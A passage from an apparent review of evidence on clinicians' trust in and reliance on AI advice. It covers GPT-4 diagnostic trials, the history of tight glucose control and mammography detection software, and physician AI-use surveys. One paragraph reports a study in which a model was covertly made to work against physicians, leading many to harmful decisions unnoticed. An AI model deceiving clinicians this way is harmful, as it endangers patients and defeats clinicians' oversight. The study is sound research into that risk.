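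Gaube and colleagues found the lower ratings for AI advice only among radiologists. Even in 2021, the other physicians in their study, who worked in internal and emergency medicine and had less expertise in reading X-rays, showed no such preference. The newer result may therefore be a sign that doctors judge the source less when the question is outside their own specialty, rather than that they came to accept AI in the five years between the two studies. Treating AI and human advice alike is also good calibration only if the two are equally reliable. An internist who did so just after an update made the AI much more or less reliable would trust at least one of them too much or too little.

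### Correct advice that doctors did not use

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known evidence of underreliance. The trial, which ran in late 2023, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose difficult cases with GPT-4 and their usual reference works or with the reference works alone. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

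Some of the doctors probably ignored good advice, which is how many readers explained the result, but others may never have received it. The researchers wrote a careful prompt that contained the whole case, while the doctors typed whatever they liked. A doctor who asked GPT-4 only about the side effects of one drug would not have seen its diagnosis, so she could not have rejected it. The trial was also small, and its results were compatible with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8.

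The same research group ran a second trial with GPT-4 on decisions after diagnosis, such as which tests to order and which treatment to start. It enrolled 92 physicians between November 2023 and April 2024, who received information about each patient in stages, as they would in a hospital. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. Mitchell (2025), writing for the hospital that helped run the trial, reports in *Better Together* that physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone and spent nearly two minutes longer on each case than physicians without it. Their answers had the potential to cause mild to moderate harm in 3.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% for physicians without GPT-4.

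The difference in tasks probably explains the two trials' different results. The trials began within a day of each other and used the same model, so doctors had not learned to use AI better in between. On the management cases, GPT-4 was only slightly better than the doctors, so they had little good advice to ignore.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that addressed the problem of doctors never seeing the AI's advice. The researchers gave 70 clinicians a customised version of GPT-4. The clinician and the AI each assessed every case, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. Some clinicians saw the AI's assessment before making their own, and others saw it afterwards. The trial's 2025 preprint reports average accuracy of 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the clinician-first group, a difference that was not statistically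 significant. Accuracy was 75% with conventional resources, and the AI alone scored 90%.

The three trials can be compared by how much of the AI's advantage the doctors gained when they used it:

| Trial | How far the AI alone outscored doctors without AI | How much doctors gained with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, published 2024 | 16 points after adjustment | 2 points |
| Management, published 2025 | about 7 points | 6.5 points |
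| Diagnosis with a synthesis, published 2026 | 15 points | 7 points (clinician first) or 10 points (AI first) |

Doctors who used the AI gained about an eighth of its advantage over unaided doctors in the first diagnosis trial, and between a half and two thirds in the second. Both trials used a form of GPT-4, so a better way of working with the AI is a plausible cause of the increase. But the trials involved different doctors, and the first trial's margin of error included a gain of 7 points, so part of the increase may be due to chance.

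The lack of a difference between the two orders should also be interpreted cautiously. An AI that gives its diagnosis first might lead a clinician to a wrong diagnosis that she would not have made alone, but this can rarely happen when the AI is right in 90% of cases. To measure that risk, researchers would have to compare the two orders using planted errors, as Qazi and colleagues did for a single way of working.

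Some specialists rely on AI very little even when they cannot avoid seeing its advice. Choudhury and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on wrong advice but mostly kept to their own judgement. Dermatologists classify skin images every day, while the nurses in the vignette experiment were doing an unfamiliar job, which may explain why the nurses accepted more of the AI's advice.

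### Both mistakes in the same clinicians

In the vignette experiment, participants on average accepted between five and six of the 11 wrong recommendations and rejected one or two of the 10 correct ones. Surveys and newspaper articles often attribute these two mistakes to separate groups of doctors, enthusiasts and sceptics. Choudhury and colleagues report totals for all participants together, so a few determined sceptics could account for many of the rejections. But 15 of the 68 participants did not accept the correct advice at the seventeenth vignette, so the rejections did not all come from a few people.

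*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) gives better evidence that reliance varies within one person, because it tested the same physicians on familiar and unfamiliar cases. In this small study, nine primary care physicians wrote a plan for each patient, read an AI's recommendations and then revised the plan if they wished. They left 22.1% of their plans unchanged for ordinary clinic patients but only 7.5% for patients who needed a specialist. On the specialist cases, the AI's advice raised the share of evidence-based recommendations that their plans followed from 30.2% to 60.4%.

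It makes sense for physicians to rely on an AI where they know least, because its advice can add the most there, but that is also where they are least able to notice its errors. The same doctor could therefore rely too much on the AI for a rare heart condition and too little for a routine cough. The students studied by Jones and colleagues behaved similarly, resisting the AI's advice when they were confident and accepting it when they were not.

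A doctor who leaves out some of an AI's advice is not always underrelying on it. A language model can easily list every test in the textbook, and *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* cites earlier work in which models recommended broader and more expensive testing than the treating physicians. A primary care doctor who has fifteen minutes and a patient who pays for her own blood tests has good reason to choose two items from a list of nine. A trial that scored the doctor against the full list would count the other seven as missed.

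A clinician can accept wrong advice and reject correct advice within one decision. In 2023, Sivaraman and colleagues observed intensive care clinicians using an AI that recommended treatments. The clinicians often accepted one part of a recommendation and rejected another, or delayed acting. If the accepted part was wrong and the rejected part was right, counting the whole recommendation as either accepted or rejected would not record either error properly.

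*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) uses a finer measure of reliance on AI advice. About 230 critical care physicians, most of them lung specialists, planned treatment for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers arranged the possible treatments on a grid and compared the plans of physicians who had seen the AI's advice with the plans of those who had not. They recorded separately whether physicians moved towards the treatments the AI had mentioned, neighbouring treatments or others. The measure can therefore capture partial reliance, as when a physician rejects a recommended dose but chooses one closer to it than she would have chosen alone.

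### What the trials leave out about changing AI

None of these trials replaced the AI with a newer version partway through. Each measured how clinicians responded to one system over an hour or so, so it is good evidence about the mistakes they make but weak evidence about how they adjust. Choudhury and colleagues came closest, because they gave participants feedback and the advice got worse after a good start. But they fixed the whole sequence in advance and included no lasting improvement, so they could not test whether cautious clinicians would be too slow to notice one.

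The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial were in some ways like doctors whose familiar AI has become worse without warning. They had spent 20 hours learning about language models, and then half of them received ChatGPT advice that contained errors in half of the cases. That group's lower scores suggest that many did not become wary in time, but 75 minutes is too short to show whether they would have become wary within a week.

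*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker example. The 225 physicians in the study made harmful decisions 2% of the time with a helpful AI and 49% of the time when, without their knowledge, the same model was made to work against them. Of the 190 physicians who made such decisions with the hostile version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. An ordinary update isn't designed to deceive, so its errors should be easier to catch. But if most physicians overlook a change this large, they are unlikely to notice that an AI's error rate has gone from 5% to 8%.

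There is less evidence about how trust responds when AI improves. Choudhury and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues, outside medicine, in which trust sometimes fell even as a system became more reliable, and people who had used a bad system were slow to trust it again. It is unknown whether doctors would respond the same way to an AI aid that had performed poorly for a year.

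Comparing trials from different years cannot fill the gap, because the doctors, cases and ways of working change along with the model. Results can also go out of date quickly. In the management trial, published in February 2025, doctors using GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone. But OpenAI had released o1-preview five months earlier, and Brodeur and colleagues found that its median score on the same five cases was more than double GPT-4's. The trial could not test whether doctors who had learned to get the most from GPT-4 would take full advantage of the newer model or treat it as only slightly better. An hour-long experiment also cannot show how a tool's reputation changes over years. The history of older decision aids, such as mammography software, is more useful for that (see "How fast medicine took up and gave up earlier practices and tools").

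A trial of how clinicians adjust to a more accurate AI would need about 236 participants, slightly more than the 225 physicians whom Barrit and colleagues recruited. All the clinicians would first use one version of the AI, with feedback, for long enough to form habits. The researchers would then move a random half of them to a more accurate version and compare how often the two halves accept correct advice. In the vignette experiment that rate was 83.5%. To detect a rise to 90%, the usual sample-size formula requires about 423 correct recommendations in each half. Clinicians differ a lot in how readily they accept advice, so with 10 recommendations each and an intracluster correlation of 0.2, the trial would need about 118 clinicians in each half. With a third group of the same size, the researchers could announce the update to some clinicians and not to others, and measure how much of any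 adjustment comes from being told and how much from experience.

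## How fast medicine took up and gave up earlier practices and tools

Hospital records cover the years over which habits and reputations form. They show how quickly intensive care doctors adopted a treatment after one trial favoured it, and what they did when a larger trial found that it increased deaths. They also show how a computer aid for reading mammograms spread across the United States and stayed in use after researchers found no benefit from it.

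### Tight glucose control in intensive care

Severe illness raises blood sugar, even in people without diabetes. In 2001, Greet Van den Berghe and her team in Leuven, Belgium, published a trial of tight glucose control, in which staff gave insulin to keep patients' blood glucose between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), roughly the level of a healthy person before breakfast. Patients in the comparison group got insulin only if their glucose rose above 215 mg/dL. All 1,548 patients were on ventilators in one surgical unit. Of the patients under tight control, 4.6% died in intensive care, compared with 8.0% of the comparison group.

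Professional organisations then pushed hospitals to adopt tight glucose control quickly, in medical as well as surgical units, according to NEJM Journal Watch. *Benefits and risks of tight glucose control in critically ill adults* (2008) reports that two prominent guidelines relied largely on that one trial. The Leuven team itself could not reproduce the result in its hospital's medical unit.

In March 2009, a much larger trial called NICE-SUGAR found the opposite. Finfer, Chittock and colleagues (2009), in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, randomly assigned 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals to a target of 81 to 108 mg/dL or to a looser one of 180 or less. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the tight-control group had died, compared with 24.9% of the others, or one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. Blood sugar fell to a dangerous 40 mg/dL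 or less in 6.8% of patients under tight control and 0.5% under looser control. NICE-SUGAR also compared tight control with a better alternative than the earlier trial had, because staff started insulin in the comparison group at 180 rather than 215.

Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, looked for the effects of both trials in the records of 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. They used an interrupted time series, which fits one line to the data before an event, here the publication of each trial, and another to the data after it, then tests whether the level jumped or the slope changed.

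Niven and colleagues used each patient's most extreme glucose reading from the first day in intensive care. They counted a reading of 80 to 110 as tight control, below 70 as low blood sugar and 180 or above as high. The table gives their results. The shares at the end of the study come from Bejaimal's *Tight glycemic control common in ICUs despite evidence-based literature*. The changes are relative, so a rise of 1.7% raises a share from 17.2% to about 17.5%.

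| First-day glucose | Share before the Leuven trial | Change per quarter after the Leuven trial | Change after NICE-SUGAR | Share at the end of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight control | 17.2% | up 1.7% | none | 27.5% |
| Low | 3.0% | up 2.5% | immediate drop of 22.4%, then none | 5.2% |
| High | 40.2% | down 0.6% | none | 33.0% |

Adoption was also slow. About 17% of patients were already in the tight-control range before the Leuven trial gave doctors a reason to aim for it. A rise of 1.7% a quarter compounds to a share of about 28% over the seven years and four months between the trials, so the trial and the guidelines together had brought about one patient in nine into that range.

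American doctors may have responded to NICE-SUGAR more than the table's "none" suggests. If the earlier trend had continued to the end of 2012, about 36% of patients would have been under tight control, but the share stayed near 28%. NICE-SUGAR may have stopped adoption without reversing it. Adoption might also have levelled off anyway, and Niven and colleagues could not rule that out because they had no comparison group of unaffected hospitals.

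The study's main weakness is that it uses first-day glucose as a proxy for a treatment decision. The analysis did not include the doctor's target or the amount of insulin the patient received. Some patients have a reading of 100 without insulin, while others arrive with a reading of 250 and are still above 180 that evening, whatever their doctor intends. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* (Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues, 2013) cites a German survey in which 65% of units believed they practised tight control for patients with sepsis, but only 6% of patients were in the tight range.

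Kaukonen and colleagues defend first-day glucose as a measure by citing an earlier study of more than 8,000 patients, in which the first-day average differed from the whole-stay average by only about 3 mg/dL. This is good evidence that the first day resembles the rest of the stay, but we can learn little from it about what doctors were trying to achieve.

Another problem is that each patient counts in only one category. A patient whose glucose would have fallen to 65 in 2008 might have fallen only to 95 in 2010, after the unit became more careful, and so moved from "low" to "tight control". Such patients could offset others who left the tight range. But the number of patients with low blood sugar fell by only about 1.4 in 100, too few to hide a return to the 2001 level of tight control.

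### Two countries' units that never adopted it, and seven that gave it up

In Australia and New Zealand, doctors had almost no tight glucose control to give up. Kaukonen and colleagues studied 176,505 patients in 49 units in the two years before and the two years after NICE-SUGAR. They classed a unit as practising tight control if its median patient had an average first-day glucose below about 116 mg/dL. No unit met that standard in either period. Average glucose rose only from 143 to 145 mg/dL, although the share of patients with moderately low blood sugar fell by 14%.

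Finfer and colleagues list several reasons for clinicians to hold back from tight glucose control before 2009: the danger of low blood sugar, doubts about whether earlier results applied elsewhere, the difficulty of reaching the target and the extra work. Hospitals in Australia and New Zealand also recruited 87.5% of the patients in NICE-SUGAR, and doctors who are still testing a treatment have less reason to assume it works. Kaukonen and colleagues had too few early records to study the years just after the Leuven trial, so some units could have tried tight control and dropped it before 2007.

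*Trends in practice of blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2015) followed seven Dutch intensive care units from September 2008 to July 2014. Over that period, average glucose rose and the shares of normal and low readings fell. Some changes came after the NICE-SUGAR trial and the 2012 revision of international sepsis guidelines, but changes were more frequent after units revised their own guidelines.

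The three records show slow adoption that stopped in the United States, no detectable adoption in Australia and New Zealand, and retreat in the Dutch units. Seven units are too few to represent a country, and the studies measured glucose in different ways. Still, the Dutch results suggest that doctors can abandon a practice. Nurses follow their unit's protocol when they adjust insulin, so a new trial may make little difference to their work until someone rewrites the protocol.

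### Why evidence of harm changed so little

Clinicians at the bedside could not have noticed the extra deaths. Many patients in intensive care die whatever their glucose target, and the difference between the groups in NICE-SUGAR was only 2.6 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small takes about 4,500 patients on each target, by the sample-size formula used earlier for AI errors. A unit that treats 500 such patients a year would need nine years with tight control and nine without it.

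Severe low blood sugar is much easier to notice. It appears on a glucose meter within hours, and by the same formula, detecting the difference between 6.8% and 0.5% takes only about 135 patients per group. This could explain why low blood sugar fell at once in American units while tight control continued. Doctors may have become more careful about a harm they could measure without giving up the treatment that caused it. The timing fits this explanation, but Niven and colleagues did not ask doctors for their reasons.

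Pride may also slow de-adoption. Hayley Gershengorn, an intensive care physician at the University of Miami, told a 2018 conference that doctors are slow to change partly because "this means admitting we were wrong before" (HealthManagement, *ISICEM18 Keep calm and stop what you're doing*). A doctor who has told families for years that tight control saves lives has more to admit than one who never used it.

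*The De-adoption of Low-value Clinical Practices in Adult Critical Care Medicine* (Niven, 2015), a doctoral thesis, reviewed 109 publications on de-adoption, or giving up existing practices. The most common approach was to wait for published research to change practice by itself, and it was also the least successful.

Some of the slowness is sensible, however. Niven also looked at intensive care findings that other researchers had tried to replicate, and 49% of them were reversed, so a doctor has good reason to wait for a second trial before adopting a treatment. A commentary published with the glucose study recommended phasing in new practices gradually, according to ACP's *ICUs were faster to adopt tight glycemic control than to deadopt it* (2015).

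The finding of harm also needed revision. *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) combined the records of more than 14,000 patients from 20 trials. In hospital, 27.3% of patients died under tight control and 26.8% under conventional control, a difference that chance could easily explain. A doctor who averaged the Leuven and NICE-SUGAR results in 2009 would have expected almost no effect on deaths, close to this estimate. She would still have had good reason to stop using tight control, because it more than tripled the risk of severe low blood sugar with no offsetting benefit.

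### Mammography software that spread without helping

Computer-aided detection is older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays) for a radiologist to judge. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 after promising tests on selected images.

A later test of this kind shows the software's appeal. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that had originally passed as normal, including 31 from women who developed cancer before their next screening. With the software, the radiologists flagged 42.1% of the cancer cases, compared with 32.2% without it. But they also wanted to recall 23.9% of the women without cancer, compared with 16.9%. About a quarter of the mammograms in the test were cancer cases, compared with about one in 200 in ordinary screening.

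Radiologists rarely used computer-aided detection software until they were paid more for it. In 2001, they used it for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payment in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using the software for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. The spread of digital mammography, which made the software easier to run, probably also increased its use.

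*How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) tracked this growth by counting billing codes, so its figures show only how often someone charged for the software. The bill would have been the same whether the radiologist studied the software's marks or ignored them.

Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 that they read without it, from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists worked at 66 American facilities. The researchers used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year, including those whose mammograms had looked normal, so the comparison avoided the selective feedback that radiologists get in their own practice.

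| Result | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, as a share of all cancers | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Cancers detected by the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The software improved none of these results. Excluding each radiologist's first year with it made no difference, so inexperience was not the explanation. Radiologists who used it found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth confined to the milk ducts that may never spread, but they did not find a greater number of invasive cancers. HealthDay's *Computer-aided detection tied to increase in DCIS diagnoses* reports the same link to early growths in a study of 163,099 older women.

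The alarming result in the last row of the table is uncertain, partly because those 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without the software. At the study's average cancer rate, these would include about 230 cancers, so a few dozen missed or caught by chance could change the result considerably. Lehman and colleagues also did not assign the software at random, and clinics that used it may have differed from those that did not. The study is strong evidence against a large benefit and weaker evidence of harm.

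False marks help explain the failure. In the most optimistic case Lehman and colleagues consider, the software would help find one more cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would have to dismiss at least 10,000 false marks to find five more cancers. After a few months, dismissing the marks would become routine.

The software's missing marks may have done more harm than its false ones. Lehman and colleagues cite an experiment by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible growth abnormal if the software had not marked it. This supports Karraz and Shahin's hypothesis that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

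### Why clinics kept the software

American clinics kept paying for the software as negative results accumulated. A survey reported by Radiology Business found it at 91.4% of digital mammography facilities in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016, the year after Lehman and colleagues published their study. The survey used a random sample of 400 facilities from about 8,500, according to MedImaging International's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017). A sample that size could miss a decline of two or three points, but it would have shown a widespread one.

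Money is the most obvious reason. The software cost more than $400 million a year, and clinics could pass much of that cost to insurers. A clinic that dropped it while Medicare still paid for it would have lost income. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, who had studied the software for years, wrote a commentary on the 2015 results, titled *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* in The Hospitalist.

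Habit and convenience also helped keep the software in use. Once a clinic has installed it, a radiologist can ignore a mark in a second, while removing the system requires a meeting and perhaps a new contract. A radiologist may also worry about having to explain in court why she switched off a tool that might have marked a cancer she missed.

None of these reasons requires anyone to trust the software. In a large experiment cited by Lehman and colleagues, its marks had no overall effect on how radiologists interpreted digital mammograms. A tool can therefore be in nine out of ten clinics while its users give its advice almost no weight. The survey of facilities measured adoption, so it isn't evidence of overreliance.

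### Newer AI readers and the MASAI trial

Newer AI systems learn to recognise cancer from large collections of mammograms, whereas programmers largely chose the features that the older software looked for. In 2022, most evidence for the newer systems still came from outside routine practice. Some had matched expert readers in studies, but Koh, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, judged that there was not enough real-world evidence to recommend them widely for breast screening.

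The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, has since provided much stronger evidence. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, as European guidelines recommend (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*). In the other group, an AI system called Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

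Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings.

Those results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups.

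A better algorithm may be only part of why MASAI's results differed from the American ones. The American software marked mammograms for a single radiologist, while the Swedish system also decided which mammograms a second radiologist should read. This focused radiologists on the riskiest images and spared them much of the routine work. The trial tested only one product in one country's screening programme.

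The trial also took a long time, because researchers had to wait for interval cancers to appear. Women had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, and the main result came more than three years after the last woman joined. A hospital that bought the system on the day of publication would have had strong evidence, but about a version from 2021 (see "How far published evidence trails current models").

### Whether the old software spoiled the reputation of the new

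A radiologist who dismissed thousands of false marks in 2010 might well ignore a much better AI reader today. This is plausible because people in laboratory studies carried a low opinion of an AI from one task to the next, and sometimes from one product to another. But there is little direct evidence from radiologists.

The closest experiment used videos to change radiologists' attitudes to AI. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, asked 92 radiologists to read 15 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Of the 30 suggestions, one for each breast, eight were wrong. In one part of the study, radiologists first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both, or watched no video. Radiologists tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, and the videos made little difference.

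This is mild evidence that a poor general opinion of AI does not necessarily reduce reliance on it. But a few minutes of warnings are a weak substitute for ten years of false marks, and the study did not compare radiologists who had used the old software with those who had not. Such a comparison should be possible, since the radiologists studied by Lehman and colleagues included 82 who had always used the software and 82 who had never used it. Researchers could recruit similar groups of about the same age, give both the same new AI reader and count how often they reject its correct marks.

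The adoption figures are not enough to answer the question either. About 92% of digital facilities still had the old software in 2016, so disappointment had not led clinics to remove it. But clinics had financial reasons to keep it, and individual radiologists could have lost all trust in it by then.

Some of the old distrust would be worth keeping, because the earlier software looked good in tests on selected images and then failed to help in ordinary practice. A radiologist who remembers this has good reason to discount a similar test of a new AI reader, but not to discount MASAI, which tested the AI in routine screening and counted the cancers that appeared later. If she dismisses both because "we tried computers in 2005", she is ignoring MASAI's much better evidence.

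### How far the comparison with AI holds

Tight glucose control with insulin did not change between 2001 and 2009, so every patient added to what researchers knew about the same treatment. An AI aid can improve or get worse while its users are still judging the previous version. A model family that lasts six to nine months would have had ten to fifteen successors in the seven years and four months between the two glucose trials.

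Slow reactions therefore have different consequences for insulin and AI. A unit that kept tight blood sugar control after 2009 went on exposing its patients to low blood sugar until it stopped. A hospital that is slow to remove a poor AI aid may find that an update has fixed it, and one that acts on a trial of an old version may remove a tool that has since become useful. A hospital may also keep a system because of a good trial, even though an update has since introduced new errors. Hospitals therefore need to know which version of an AI system the evidence describes, a question that never arose with insulin.

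The speed of adoption in these records is also a poor measure of how fast beliefs change. Payment preceded the rapid spread of mammography software, local guidelines preceded many of the Dutch changes, and German units were wrong about their own practice. A doctor may have changed her mind about tight glucose control within a week in 2009 but followed the old protocol for three more years. An estimate of her prior strength based on the American glucose record would then be far too high.

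Contracts, protocols and payment could cause similar delays for AI that a hospital buys and builds into its records system. But a doctor can open a chatbot on her phone between patients and abandon it the same afternoon. Individual clinicians had less freedom with the glucose protocol and the mammography software, so the history of both probably understates how quickly chatbot use can rise or fall (see "Surveys and usage records of clinicians working with AI").

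## Surveys and usage records of clinicians working with AI

In early 2026, 72% of American physicians in a national survey said they used AI in their practice, up from 38% in 2023. AI use has spread much faster than tight glucose control did in American intensive care units. But surveys and usage records show more clearly how many clinicians use AI than how much they trust it or whether that trust is justified.

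### What the American Medical Association counted

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,081 physicians in 2023, 1,183 in 2024 and 1,692 in January and February 2026. It gave them a list of AI applications, such as writing visit notes or helping with diagnosis, and asked which they currently used. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports the results for all three years.

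| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses at least one application | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure which applications the practice offers | not an option | 18% | 9% |
| Uses none | 62% | 34% | 19% |
| AMA's headline figure | 38% | 66% | 81% |

The headline figures for 2024 and 2026 count unsure physicians as AI users. The AMA announced in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that over 80% of physicians now used AI professionally. The exact figure was 81%, but 9 percentage points of that were physicians who did not know what their practice offered. Henry (2025), in the AMA news article *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*, compared the 66% for 2024 with the 38% for 2023, when physicians could not answer that they were unsure.

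This changes when most of the growth appears to have happened. By the headline figures, use rose by 28 percentage points between 2023 and 2024 and by 15 over the next two years. If only definite users are counted, the increases are 10 and 24 points. Some of the unsure physicians may have been using AI without recognising it, so the true increase from 2024 to 2026 could be between 6 and 33 points.

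Other changes make the years harder to compare. The AMA lengthened its list of applications from 15 to 17, which gave physicians more chances to tick one. It also began to include people who had not finished the questionnaire, and only 1,342 of the 1,692 participants answered the question about use. Even if none of the other 350 used AI, 57% of participants would be users, still above the 2024 figure.

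Physicians took up some applications much faster than others. Between 2024 and 2026, the share using AI to summarise medical research and standards of care rose from 13% to 39%, while the share using it to help with diagnosis rose only from 12% to 17%. The survey listed both applications in both years, so the longer list cannot explain the difference.

In the AMA's surveys, the share of physicians who thought AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients rose from 65% in 2023 to 76% in 2026. Because AI also became more reliable in those years, this increase could be too large, too small or about right. To find out, we would need to compare physicians' estimates of how often a particular tool was correct with its measured accuracy, but the AMA published no such estimates.

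A count of users also does not show how much they use AI. The AMA would count a doctor who consults a chatbot once a week the same as one who consults it for every patient. Bagla and colleagues (2026) surveyed hospitalists, doctors who care for patients on hospital wards. Two-thirds had started using AI without oversight from their institution, but most used it in fewer than a quarter of patient encounters.

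### A million clinicians' questions

Usage records do not depend on what respondents remember or recognise as AI. In October 2026, *JAMA* published a study of OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the number of clinicians who used the platform each month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, doubling every 11 or 12 weeks on average.

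Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 952,008 American clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million questions over that period. This is an average of about 285 questions each, too few for a user to detect a fall in an AI's error rate from 10% to 5%, even if they learned the right answer to every question. Most clinicians must have adopted the platform for reasons other than a careful record of its accuracy.

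Speed was probably one reason clinicians used AI. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026), a family doctor's blog post, compares the new study of clinicians' AI use with older research. Around 2000, family physicians looked for answers to only 36% of the questions that came up during visits, and spent less than two minutes on each search on average. In a 2022 study, online resources could answer 93% of clinical questions, but retrieving an answer took more than five minutes for 32% of questions. A doctor who would otherwise leave a question unanswered may reasonably use an AI that she only partly trusts.

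*OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the study, reports that 90% of users returned from one month to the next. If every user had the same 10% chance of leaving each month, 53% would remain after six months. The real figure is probably higher, because occasional users are more likely to leave than regular ones. Many clinicians therefore used the platform long enough to go through at least one model update.

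Physicians asked about treatment and management (33.1% of questions) more often than diagnosis (13.9%), but most trials and benchmarks of medical AI concern diagnosis. A physician who reads that AI beats doctors at diagnosis therefore learns little about whether it will give the right dose.

The records also show that the AMA's categories understate how much AI affects patient care. About 52% of the questions concerned a decision about a particular patient. A physician who asks OpenEvidence which antibiotic to prescribe might report this to the AMA as summarizing research, even though she is about to act on the answer.

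Clinicians often asked about subjects outside their own field. Such questions made up between 35% and 88% of questions within each specialty, and 70% of surgeons' questions were about nonsurgical topics. Emergency medicine had the highest share, which may partly reflect how the researchers sorted topics, since emergency physicians routinely treat heart attacks and broken bones. Still, many clinicians rely on the platform for subjects in which they are least able to recognise its mistakes, and clinicians in experiments accept a good deal of wrong advice (see "Experiments with doctors and nurses").

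Younger physicians used the platform most. Those within ten years of graduation accounted for a share of use about two and a half times their share of the workforce. They have less experience to check an answer against, but also less to unlearn when an update improves the AI.

The study did not measure whether the answers were correct, whether clinicians believed them or what happened to patients. An accompanying editorial, quoted in Common Sense Family Doctor, warned that "engagement is not evidence of patient benefit". Three of the study's authors worked for OpenEvidence, and the *JAMA* Network licenses content to the platform.

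Researchers have begun to measure AI accuracy on questions that clinicians ask in practice. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had experts judge AI answers to 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence. The experts did not know which tool had written each answer. Researchers could measure trust calibration directly by also asking physicians to predict how many of the answers the experts would approve.

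Even experts' ratings are an imperfect standard. JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals, reported on another blinded test, in which physicians ranked answers to 100 real clinical questions. A researcher told JMIR that overall rankings favour general-purpose models because they write more fluently. If fluent writing sways the experts who grade an AI, it probably also sways the doctors who use it. A survey comparing the two groups would then not reveal a mistake they share.

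### Red alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has records of what clinicians did after an AI warned them. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years, complete a supervised year and then see patients on their own. In February 2024, Penda gave its clinicians AI Consult, which commented on a visit when they clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

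In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that needed no click. As an officer filled in the patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviewed each part and returned one of three colours. Green meant no concerns. Yellow meant a moderate concern, which the officer could choose to read about. Red meant a serious concern and opened a pop-up. The officer had to acknowledge the pop-up but could then continue without changing anything.

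Penda randomly chose half of the officers in each clinic to see these alerts. For the other half, the software ran silently, so Penda could count the alerts they would have seen. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups across 39,849 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. They counted a visit as "left in red" if the last review of any part of the record was still red.

| Share of visits | Officers who saw alerts, at the start | Officers who saw alerts, at the end | Officers who saw no alerts |
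|---|---|---|---|
| First review of any part was red | 45% | 35% | 45% to 50% throughout |
| Left in red | 35% to 40% | 20% | 35% to 40% at the start, 40% at the end |

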